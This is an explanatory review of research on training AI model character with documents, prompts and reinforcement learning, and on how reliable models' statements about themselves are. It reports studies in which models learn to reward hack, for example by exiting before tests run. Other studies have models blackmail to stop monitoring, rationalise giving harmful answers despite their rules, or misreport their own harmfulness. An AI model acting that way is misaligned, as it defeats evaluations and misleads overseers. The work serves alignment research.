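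The group then asked the models to choose between a good and a bad action in thousands of short scenarios. The researchers had written documents to match the scenarios taken from articles, but not those taken from a textbook.

| Training text about AI | Bad choices, article scenarios | Bad choices, textbook scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| What the web normally contains | 45% | 40% |
| Most of it filtered out | 31% | 22% |
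| Web text plus documents about misbehaving AIs | 51% | 40% |
| Web text plus documents about well-behaved AIs | 9% | 6% |

Adding good examples had a larger effect than filtering out bad ones. All the models then went through the same post-training, on over two million conversations and 270,000 pairs of preferred and rejected replies. With a system prompt asking for a helpful, honest and harmless assistant, the model trained on documents about well-behaved AIs made the bad choice in 9% of cases in the article scenarios, compared with 34% for the model trained on ordinary web text. A general instruction to be good therefore wasn't as effective as training on the documents, though a prompt as detailed as the documents might have come closer.

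Models' behaviour didn't always shift towards what their training documents described. After post-training, the model trained on documents about misbehaving AIs chose badly less often than the one trained on ordinary web text. Tice and colleagues suggest that post-training may suppress bad behaviour more easily in a model that has learned more about it.

The tests also strongly favoured the documents. On average, about 2,800 documents about good behaviour covered each article scenario, and even the textbook scenarios used the same two-choice format. The group trained each kind of model only once and didn't use reinforcement learning. The documents also described AIs in general, so the prompt had to connect them to the model by identifying it as an AI assistant.

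Minder and colleagues ran a better test of timing by inserting first-person reflections into pretraining data. They trained two models on the same tokens, with the reflections appearing throughout pretraining for one and only in the final stage for the other. Only the early reflections improved choices in moral dilemmas. The advantage of starting early grew with scale, from about 4 percentage points in a model with 1.7 billion parameters to 19 points in a model with 3 billion that had trained on five times as much text. But adding the reflections late worked at least as well for resisting jailbreaks.

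Tice and colleagues found much less benefit from starting early. After post-training, a model that had read their documents throughout training made bad choices 13.2% of the time. The rate was 15.2% for a model that had read about a tenth as many, all in the last 1% of training. Their documents closely matched the test scenarios, so late exposure may have been enough. The dilemmas in the reflection study tested values in situations that the training data didn't target, and those values may take longer to learn.

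Minder and colleagues then trained their finished assistants on 60,000 examples of chemistry teaching material unrelated to the assistant's values. Afterwards, all the models followed the constitution less well and chose badly more often in the dilemmas, but those with early reflections remained ahead. Resistance to jailbreaks was much less durable. On one set of harmful requests, the jailbreak success rate rose from about 2% to between 20% and 60%, and early reflections gave no clear protection. Mixing in 3,000 of the original safety examples brought the rate back to about 2%.

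A trained identity can therefore weaken even when the new training doesn't conflict with it, and some parts weaken faster than others. Occasional practice seems to remedy this with little extra training. The scores warrant some caution because the models couldn't answer with a single letter after chemistry training, so the group had to change how it posed the dilemmas. The scores also don't show whether the link between the assistant and the described character would survive reinforcement learning.

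### When capability training matters more

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026) tested the documents from *Alignment Pretraining* under conditions closer to those of a commercial reasoning model. The researchers started with a pretrained model about the size of OpenAI's o4-mini. They trained one copy on 230,000 documents about well-behaved AIs (about 340 million tokens), a second on the same number of documents about misbehaving AIs, and a third on neither set. They then gave all three the same training in maths, coding and question answering, including reinforcement learning, but no safety training.

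On the original two-choice questions, the copies ranked in the expected order, but the differences were smaller than before. The order mostly disappeared in more realistic conversations, where both copies trained on documents behaved at least as well as the copy without them. One exception was a blackmail test, in which the copy trained on documents about well-behaved AIs did better than the copy trained on documents about misbehaving ones. When the copies worked as agents, their average scores didn't differ significantly. Additional reinforcement learning changed behaviour in these tests more than either set of documents did.

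OpenAI's researchers suggest that both sets made alignment more prominent to the model, so their topic had more effect than their message. Similarly, in the reward-hacking study, even documents about a Claude that never cheats made the model reason more about reward.

OpenAI's results conflict with Anthropic's less directly than they seem to, because the experiments differed in two ways. Anthropic's documents described Claude and its constitution, while OpenAI's described assorted fictional AIs, so the model had less reason to apply them to itself. Anthropic also followed the documents with harmlessness training, which could build on them, while OpenAI left out safety training to isolate the documents' effect. Researchers could test which difference matters by putting Anthropic's kind of document through OpenAI's kind of post-training.

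Training on conflicting data may weaken the effects of earlier documents more than unrelated training does. According to Khursheed and colleagues, a small fraction of conflicting fine-tuning data erased the effects of the documents tested in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (Baines, Bostock and colleagues, 2026).

Rewarding good character directly might make it last longer. At OpenAI, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to strengthen beneficial traits in realistic scenarios, as described in *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models*. The improvement spread to subjects outside the training and persisted under adversarial pressure. Khursheed and colleagues add that these models resisted harmful fine-tuning better than a comparison model trained with the same amount of compute. The models in this work practised the behaviour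 and were rewarded for it, whereas documents only describe it.

### Inoculation by prompt and by documents

Learning to cheat on coding tests during training can cause emergent misalignment. Inoculation prompting tries to prevent this by telling the model during that training that cheating is acceptable in this setting. The model still learns to cheat, but the cheating is no longer a sign of bad character.

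*Shallow Beliefs* examines whether training on documents in advance could have the same effect. If so, developers could protect a model against later training they don't control. Earlier evidence was encouraging, since documents had taught models false facts that held up well in debates and on indirect questions.

The researchers gave Llama 3.3 70B 103 coding problems with incorrect tests, so an honest solution would fail. The model could pass by ending the program before the tests ran, or by recognising the test inputs and returning the expected outputs. The prompt included hints about both tricks. Reinforcement learning then rewarded the model for passing.

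They compared three ways of preparing the model for this training:

- Some runs used the original model and an ordinary prompt.
- Others added an inoculation prompt, for example one stating that "Reward hacking is considered aligned behavior in this case".
- The rest used an ordinary prompt but started from a model that had trained on about 56,000 documents with a similar message. One document was a magazine-style history of how AI safety researchers learned to love exploits.

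Before the reinforcement learning, training on the documents appeared to have worked. The model described reward hacking favourably, applied the idea to related tasks and defended it in debates. When the researchers showed it examples of its own cheating, it judged them less harshly than the original model did.

They then measured misalignment by averaging ten scores. Eight came from conversations in which another model probed for bad behaviour. The other two came from scenarios in which the model being tested could blackmail someone to stop a monitoring system, or frame a colleague for a financial offence to expand its role.

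Models that learned to cheat under the ordinary prompt had misalignment scores between 0.25 and 0.36, depending on the run. Those that learned under the inoculation prompt scored about as low as models that had never learned to cheat. The document-trained models scored highest, from 0.37 to 0.55, so the documents failed to protect them and seem to have made them more misaligned.

There were only four runs with documents and five with the ordinary prompt, but every run with documents scored higher for misbehavior than every run without them. If the documents made no difference, a complete separation would occur by chance about 0.8% of the time. Part of the increase came before any cheating, because the documents alone made the model misbehave more in the monitoring scenario. Leaving that scenario out made the gap less certain but did not remove it.

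The persona selection account helps explain how the prompt works. Let m be a malicious character, w a well-meaning one and s the prompt. Each time training rewards a hack, it multiplies the odds that the assistant is malicious by

p(hack | s, m) / p(hack | s, w).

Suppose the odds that the model is playing a malicious character rather than a well-meaning one start at 1 to 99, and that under an ordinary prompt the malicious character would hack 90% of the time and the well-meaning one 30%. Each hack then triples the odds, so five hacks bring them to 243 to 99, or roughly 5 to 2. If the prompt permits hacking, the well-meaning character might also hack 90% of the time. Both characters would then be equally likely to hack, so the odds would stay at 1 to 99 however often the model hacks.

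The documents should have had the same effect by teaching the model that well-meaning assistants hack too. The model learned to express this view, but it still generalised from hacking as if hacking were a sign of malice.

The researchers' explanation is that the documents had to override a link between reward hacking and misbehaviour that the model had already learned in pretraining. The documents contained 200 million tokens, very few compared with the hundreds of billions or more used in pretraining. They may even have strengthened the link by discussing the two subjects together so often.

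To check that documents could affect later learning, the researchers wrote about 19,000 more documents linking reward hacking with consequentialism, the view that an action's results determine whether it is right. The original model showed no such link, and learning to reward hack did not make it noticeably more consequentialist. A model first trained on the documents became much more consequentialist when it learned to reward hack. Documents can therefore shape what a model later learns, at least when they create a new association.

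This explanation is plausible, but the two sets of documents also differed in other ways. Consequentialism is a fairly specific way of answering ethical questions, while misalignment covers many kinds of behaviour. The study used one model, one set of coding problems and LoRA training, and the researchers think a larger or more specific corpus might work better. The documents also made a claim about cheating rather than about who the model is, so a corpus describing an assistant that has a firm character and treats these exercises as a game might give a different result.

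Inoculation prompting isn't fully reliable either. *Shallow Beliefs* notes that Golechha and colleagues found no measurable benefit from it in the models they tested. Inoculation prompts reduced misalignment overall in the document-trained model, but one of them worked unreliably, even though it repeated the documents' message.

### Rewarding a character for breaking its rules

Khursheed and colleagues tested a more thoroughly trained character, based on a constitution with five rules: avoid harm, be honest, never game an evaluation, favour America and prefer six American cheeses. They trained gpt-oss-20b first on documents about the constitution, then through context distillation, and finally with reinforcement learning that rewarded replies for following the rules. After all three stages, the model almost always chose the American cheese.

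The researchers then rewarded the models for breaking a rule. In one experiment, they rewarded answers to harmful requests phrased as maths problems. The original gpt-oss-20b gave harmful answers to 8% of such requests before this training and 82% after 60 steps. The character-trained models had reached only 60% by then, but after 120 steps they had roughly caught up with the original.

Part of this resistance did not depend on the rule against harm, since character training that left the rule out slowed the learning of harmful answers about as much as training that included it. Continuing to reward following the constitution on some of the other requests helped more, but the rate of harmful answers still reached 65% after 120 steps.

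The character did change how the models explained their behaviour. Before 92% of their harmful answers, they reasoned that their rules didn't apply (in one case because a shiv was "just a small weapon"), compared with 34% for the original model after the same training. The character-trained models could evidently still recall their rules, but had learned to interpret them to allow the rewarded answer. According to Khursheed and colleagues, Howe and Carroll saw similar reasoning when they trained a model towards a behaviour and then prompted it with a constitution that opposed that behaviour. Models can therefore find reasons to disregard both trained and prompted rules.

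After this training, the researchers tried reminding the models of the constitution. In one test they put it in the prompt, and in another they started the model's reasoning with a reminder of it. Neither reminder brought the rate of harmful answers close to its original level.

The second experiment rewarded models for cheating on coding tasks. The original model's rate of cheating on one set of impossible problems rose from 3% to 38%, and the character-trained models also learned to cheat. Mixing in questions about the constitution, with rewards for good answers, made no difference on these tasks. But on short writing tasks with an obvious way to cheat, such as a thank-you note graded by how often it uses words like "grateful", the character-trained models still cheated about half as often as the original.

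A character can therefore stop following a rule in situations where training rewards breaking it, but still partly follow it in others. Similarly, after learning to answer harmful requests, the character-trained models lied hardly any more than before on a test of honesty, while the original model lied more.

The cheese preference mostly survived both experiments, but the preference for America often faded, even in runs where the later training didn't reward breaking any rule. This is odd, because one version of the constitution presented the cheese preference as a consequence of its core value, favouring America. If the model had organised its preferences the same way, a weaker preference for America should have weakened its cheese preference too. The written reason for a trait may therefore be a poor guide to what makes the trait last.

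Giving reasons didn't protect the rules either. The researchers compared the version based on American interests with one that gave no reasons and one that told the model to follow the rules because its constitution assigned them. All three models became about equally harmful. Anthropic found that explanations help, but it was testing whether good behaviour spread to new situations, while this experiment tested whether it withstood rewards for the opposite. Loyalty to America is also an unusual reason not to help someone make a weapon, so the result may not apply to more common reasons.

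The experiments used a single 20-billion-parameter model and trained it on each constitution only once. The rewards were deliberately artificial, with half the requests in the first experiment phrased as maths. The character came from documents, conversations and RL together, so the results can't show how much the documents contributed.

### Matching the method to the later training

A trained identity seems most likely to last when later training supports it, as RL for harmlessness supported Claude's constitution. Unrelated training has less predictable effects. It weakened the values in the chemistry experiment but had little effect on the taste in cheese. When rewards depend on breaking a trained rule, the rule at best slows the model's shift toward breaking it, though related habits may survive in other situations.

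When a model has to learn an unwanted behaviour, a prompt can do more than documents to limit what else the model learns from it. The inoculation prompt changes the meaning of each rewarded action during training. Timing matters, since adding the constitution to the prompt after the harmful training helped very little. Control over the training also matters, because a developer that releases a model's weights can't decide which prompts other people use when they fine-tune it and has to rely on what is already in the weights.

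A prompt could also help a trained identity last through further training. To test this, researchers could start with the gpt-oss-20b that has learned to prefer American cheese and reward it for recommending Brie. Half of the runs would have no system prompt, and the other half would have one asking the model to play a French cheesemonger. If the American preference came back more strongly in the prompted runs after the prompt was removed, the prompt would have protected the trained identity by giving the model another reason to recommend Brie.

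## What a model's statements about itself show under each method

Asking gpt-oss-20b which cheese it prefers is much less work than having it plan a hundred picnics and checking which cheese it picks. If it answers "American", it may be repeating its system prompt, reciting articles from its training data, or describing how it actually chooses. The answer is strong evidence of what it would pick for a picnic only if it is describing how it actually chooses.

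### When the conduct comes first

In *Tell Me About Yourself*, Betley, Bao and colleagues (2025) tested whether models can describe habits that nobody has described to them. They call this behavioural self-awareness, defined as accurately describing one's own policies without examples in the prompt. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 500 multiple-choice questions in which the answer was always the riskier option, such as a 50% probability of winning $100 rather than a certain $50. The training data avoided words like "risk" and "chance". They trained a second model with all the answers swapped, so that it learned to choose the safer option.

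They then asked each model for a single word describing its attitude to risk:

| Model | Most common answers |
|---|---|
| Trained on risky choices | Bold (54%), aggressive (23%), reckless (20%) |
| Trained on safe choices | Cautious (100%) |
| Original GPT-4o | Balanced (34%), cautious (29%), calculated (11%) |

The difference between the trained models held across seven questions and five training runs. One question required the model to use its self-knowledge indirectly, by choosing a language for its answer. The model was told that risk-seeking agents answer in German and risk-averse agents in French, and was then asked what photosynthesis is. Llama 3.1 70B showed a similar pattern.

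In a second experiment, GPT-4o learned to play a game in which it had to get the user to say a codeword, such as "bark", without saying it first. The codeword never appeared in the training conversations, but the trained models could pick it out of a list of 100 words with over 90% accuracy. They were less accurate when asked what their goal was, but still did much better than the original model.

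The group also trained models with two codewords, one for the ordinary assistant and one for when the system prompt told it to simulate "Quanta-Lingua". When asked which of the two was more likely to steer a conversation towards a given codeword, the models gave the right answer an average probability of 0.82. But they learned more about Quanta-Lingua than about themselves. When the researchers replaced one of the two options with a tempting invented name, such as "RingBot" for the codeword "ring", the models gave the right answer a probability of 0.40 if it was Quanta-Lingua but only 0.18 if it was "you". The original GPT-4o gave 0.01 in both cases. Betley and colleagues suspect that models have preconceptions about themselves, perhaps from post-training, and almost none about Quanta-Lingua.

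Some of the self-knowledge in the first experiment was also less specific to the model than it seemed. The risk-seeking model tended to describe other people, including "my friend Lucy", as risk-seeking too, though less so. Adding examples in which six other people made the choices the original GPT-4o would have made mostly fixed this, even for people who weren't in the examples.

In these experiments, the model learned the behavior first and had no description of it to recite, so its self-description had to come from what it had learned to do. The steering-vector experiments on Gemma suggested that a single change inside the model may affect both its choices and its self-description.

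SDF reverses the order, since the model learns the description first and may not act on it. Asking a document-trained model about itself is therefore close to testing its recall, while asking a prompted model is closer to testing how well it reads its prompt. In the Pangolin experiments, even small models could recall descriptions that they rarely acted on.

### Harmful models that call themselves aligned

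A model's statements about itself can be wrong even when it was trained only on examples of behavior. In *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment*, Vaugrante, Weckauff and Hagendorff (2026) trained three sizes of GPT-4.1 on wrong trivia answers or insecure code, which made the models broadly harmful. They then retrained them on correct answers or secure code. Across the 15 original, harmful and retrained models, those that rated themselves as more harmful usually, though not always, behaved more harmfully (rank correlation 0.79).

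The models' self-ratings were less accurate after retraining. In the trivia models, measured harmfulness fell from 0.71 to 0.43 on a scale from 0 to 1, while self-rated harmfulness fell from 0.62 to 0.14. Most of the gap came from the two smaller models. The measure of harm counted only the worst of ten replies to each question, which makes it slow to improve. Even so, a developer who relied on the self-ratings would have overestimated how much retraining had reduced the harm.

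Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko (2026), in *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona*, found a much larger gap. They trained copies of Qwen 2.5 32B on six kinds of harmful data, then showed each copy descriptions of an aligned and a misaligned AI and asked which it resembled.

| Training data | Chose the misaligned description | Harmful replies, taking the worst of ten |
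|---|---|---|
| Risky financial, extreme sports or bad medical advice | 96–100% | 87–93% |
| Insecure code | 0% | 65% |
| Legal advice | 0% | 92% |
| Security advice | 0% | 97% |

The model trained on insecure code was also less likely to attribute a reply to itself if the reply was harmful. Researchers showed it one of its own replies beside an alternative and asked which it would be more likely to give. It picked its own reply 97% of the time when that reply was harmless and 14% of the time when it was very harmful.

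A forced choice between two descriptions can hide a change that a scale would detect. On a graded self-assessment, the three models that always chose the aligned description scored 0.28 to 0.41 for misalignment, compared with 0.04 for the original Qwen. The GPT-4.1 models trained on insecure code had a similar average self-rating of 0.36.

Weckauff and colleagues also point out that a model that training has made play a malicious character can call itself malicious without examining itself, because such a character would say so. Training on insecure code or legal advice may bring out harmful behaviour without the matching self-description. In a preliminary analysis, the directions in the models' activations for harmful behaviour and for self-assessment were nearly at right angles, which fits this explanation.

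### Models predicting their own behaviour

All of these models had strong habits that researchers had trained into them. Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, asked twelve ordinary models to predict their own behaviour in nine evaluations. In one, a model had to estimate, for each of many academic subjects, how often it would abandon a correct answer when a user objected. The predictions had an average correlation of only 0.04 with what the models did.

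Showing a model the exact test questions raised the correlation to 0.24. But asking the same question about "capable AI agents in general" gave 0.28, and other models' answers about themselves predicted the model's behaviour even better, at 0.35. The models' answers seem to reflect how AI assistants tend to behave, and little of how each model differs from the others. On a scale from 0 to 1, the models also rated their own harmful behaviour about 0.15 lower than that of AI agents in general.

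This can be reconciled with the experiments on risk. Betley and colleagues trained models to opposite extremes, so even a rough one-word description could tell them apart. Blandfort and Pawar asked each model to predict in which situations it would behave worse, which requires much more detailed self-knowledge. They also cite several studies in which models' stated preferences did predict behaviour in particular settings.

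### Changing the questionnaire answers with a prompt

In *The Personality Illusion*, Han, Kocielnik and colleagues (2025) studied identities set by prompts. They gave twelve models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a prompt describing an agreeable personality, then a standard personality questionnaire and a test of sycophancy. In the sycophancy test, the model answered a moral dilemma, then saw it again with a user's conflicting opinion and could change its answer.

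The group measured how well each result predicted whether the agreeable prompt was present. A rise of one standard deviation in self-reported agreeableness multiplied the odds that the prompt was present by about 52 (a regression coefficient of 3.95). The same rise in sycophancy multiplied the odds by about 1.03 (a coefficient of 0.03), which is no detectable effect. However, at least one of the three persona wordings the group tried had a modest effect on sycophancy. A prompt describing strong self-control also changed the questionnaire answers but not how much risk the models took in a card game.

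However, the expected links between traits and conduct came from research on people. An agreeable assistant might reasonably keep its own view of a moral dilemma, so the test doesn't show that persona prompts generally leave conduct unchanged. The Voldemort prompt did change GPT-4.1's advice as well as its name.

Contreras (2026), in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, built a questionnaire for language models from habits they actually have, such as refusing too much or adding unrequested disclaimers. Even on this questionnaire, the models' answers barely matched how 151 people rated their behaviour, with an average correlation of 0.09. The correlation was highest for wordiness, at 0.40.

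### A Qwen that calls itself Claude

A model may also claim an identity that appears nowhere in its prompt or its fine-tuning data. In July 2026, researchers fine-tuned open models on Claude Sonnet 4's answers to 1,000 everyday questions, after removing examples that named a model or an AI company. The pretrained model OLMo-3-32B then called itself Claude in 52.8% of its answers to questions about its identity, compared with 2.8% after training on answers written by people.

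The models had apparently associated the style with the name Claude. They could have learned this in pretraining, since pretraining data now contain a lot of text by chatbots that give their names. When the researchers rewrote the training answers in caveman English ("Me talk place names by country"), the effect almost disappeared in two of the three models they tested.

One of the models, a finished assistant named Qwen3.5-397B-A17B, called itself Claude 40.3% of the time after training on Claude's answers, compared with 4.0% after training on people's answers. The researchers then asked it 20 sensitive questions about China, five times each. The fine-tuned Qwen asserted the Chinese government's position much more often than Claude, which almost never did. It called Taiwan an inalienable part of China all five times, while Claude hedged every time.

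The everyday questions gave Qwen no examples of Claude's politics, so it would have had to infer them from the name or the style. It also didn't call itself Claude in most answers, and may have been answering as Qwen about Taiwan. A stricter test would include questions about its identity and about Taiwan in the same conversation, and count only the conversations where it claimed to be Claude. The researchers trained each version only once and consider this part of their work preliminary.

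### A model that says it has a bad goal

Suppose a shopping assistant tells a user that its real goal is to make people spend as much as possible. An investigator wants to know whether the model has a disposition to push expensive products when no prompt tells it to. Call this trait T and the confession C. Bayes' rule gives the odds of the trait after the confession:

P(T | C) / P(not T | C) = [ P(T) / P(not T) ] × [ P(C | T) / P(C | not T) ].

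The last ratio is what the confession contributes. It depends on how often a model without the trait would say the same thing, and so on where the words came from:

- The model may be repeating a prompt that states the goal. Nearly any model that follows its prompt could do this.
- It may be reciting documents that say it has the goal. A model that learned them well could do this whether or not it pushes expensive products.
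- It may be reporting a tendency. If neither the prompt nor the training data describes the goal, a model without the trait has much less reason to mention it.

The numbers in this table are all invented. The investigator starts by thinking there is a 10% chance that the model has the trait. Finding documents that allege it raises this to 20% before the model has said anything, because the documents may have taught the model to behave that way.

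| Where the goal is described | Chance of the trait before the confession | Chance of confessing with the trait | Chance of confessing without it | Chance of the trait after the confession |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In the system prompt | 10% | 95% | 90% | 10.5% |
| In training documents | 20% | 90% | 60% | 27% |
| Nowhere | 10% | 60% | 3% | 69% |

In the first case, the confession provides almost no evidence about the weights, though it could help someone who can't see the prompt infer what it contains. In the second case, finding the documents raised the investigator's estimate more than the confession did. The confession itself should cause much alarm only in the third case.

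Even then, some models confess to things they don't do. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) asked Llama 3.3 70B about four traits nobody had trained into it, such as inventing citations. It wrongly confessed on 17.5–20% of the questions, while two Qwen models did so on at most 2.5%. Replacing the invented 3% in the table with Llama's 20% would change the final figure in the last row from 69% to 25%. Using 2.5% would change it to 73%.

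A model's answer about itself can depend as much on the wording of the question as on which model is asked. Llama answered yes when asked whether it had a "hidden objective" and no when asked about a "secret objective". A version of Llama trained to have a hidden objective gave the same two answers, so neither question distinguished the two models. The trained version also falsely confessed to wanting to take over the world.

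Betley and colleagues trained some models to pursue one codeword or another depending on a number in the user's message. These models gave a probability of 0.95 to the statement that their behaviour depended in an unusual way on some feature of the message, while models trained on the same conversations, but with no link between the number and the codeword, gave it 0.75. If these were the rates at which each kind of model answered yes, the likelihood ratio would be about 1.27, and a yes would raise an investigator's estimate that a model had such a trigger from 10% to only about 12%.

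A denial is also weak evidence. With the invented numbers in the last row, a model with the trait fails to report it 40% of the time, so a denial would lower the estimate from 10% to about 4%. A Qwen model trained on bad legal advice always chose the aligned description, so its answer to that question would be uninformative.

### Checks that make a confession worth more

The easiest check is to remove the prompt. If the shopping assistant still confesses without it, the first row of the table no longer applies. But the investigator should keep a line giving the model's name, because some of Qwen3-32B's described habits appeared mostly under its own name. The complete product, including its prompt, should also be tested separately, because a model with no disposition to push expensive goods may still do so when its prompt tells it to.

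The investigator should also test conduct separately, with ordinary requests that don't mention the goal. For example, the model could be asked to recommend a printer when a cheap one and an expensive one suit the user equally well. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a model with the trait favours expensive products in 80% of tests, and a model without it appears to do so in 5%, by chance. A positive result would then multiply the odds that the model has the trait by 16. For the training documents, it would raise the estimate from 27% to 86%, and a negative result would lower it to about 7%. This assumes that the chance of a positive result is the same whether or not the model confessed, both for models with the trait and for models without it.

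An investigator can tell which row of the table applies by examining the training data. The search should cover stories and conversations as well as articles, and keywords alone aren't enough, since the data that made Qwen call itself Claude contained no mention of Claude. Where the data contain only choices, as in the experiments on risk, the investigator can also count how often the assistant in the data recommends the expensive product.

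To help estimate how often a model confesses falsely, an investigator can ask it about goals that it almost certainly doesn't have, or whether AI shopping assistants in general try to make people spend more. If the model says yes to these as well, its original confession is much weaker evidence. The investigator can also ask about both "you" and the model by name, since Anthropic found that Claude models answered differently when asked what Claude thinks and what "you" think. Repeating the original question helps little, because Blandfort and Pawar found that models' predictions about themselves were consistent from one attempt to the next but mostly wrong.

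### Documents that help to make themselves true

Training on documents can change a model's behavior as well as what it says about itself, which complicates the problem of false confessions. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained versions of Llama 3.3 70B to each have one of 14 unwanted habits, such as flattery or promoting itself. Some versions learned from conversations that demonstrated the habit, and others from 40,000 documents about fictional evaluations in which a model called PRISM-4 had shown it. The documents were enough to produce the habit when a system prompt named the model as PRISM-4. The document-trained models also confessed more readily than those trained on demonstrations, even after further training to make them confess less.

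The same documents can cause a model both to have a trait and to confess to it. Across many models, those that confess would then have the trait more often, even if no model's confession depended on its conduct. Comparing only models trained on the same documents would remove this misleading correlation.

Training a model on accurate descriptions of itself can also change it. Blandfort and Pawar fine-tuned four models on records of their own measured behaviour, to teach them to predict it. The models became better at narrow predictions like those in their training, but the training also changed their behaviour, so their predictions partly described how they had behaved before it.

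The documents about PRISM-4 were written as evaluation reports, so real evaluation reports might have similar effects. If a developer publishes a report that its shopping assistant pushes expensive products, and the report ends up in the next version's training data, that version could become more likely to say it does this and slightly more likely to do it. Testing a checkpoint saved before the model trained on the report would help investigators identify the cause. If that checkpoint already pushes expensive products, the report can't have created the habit.
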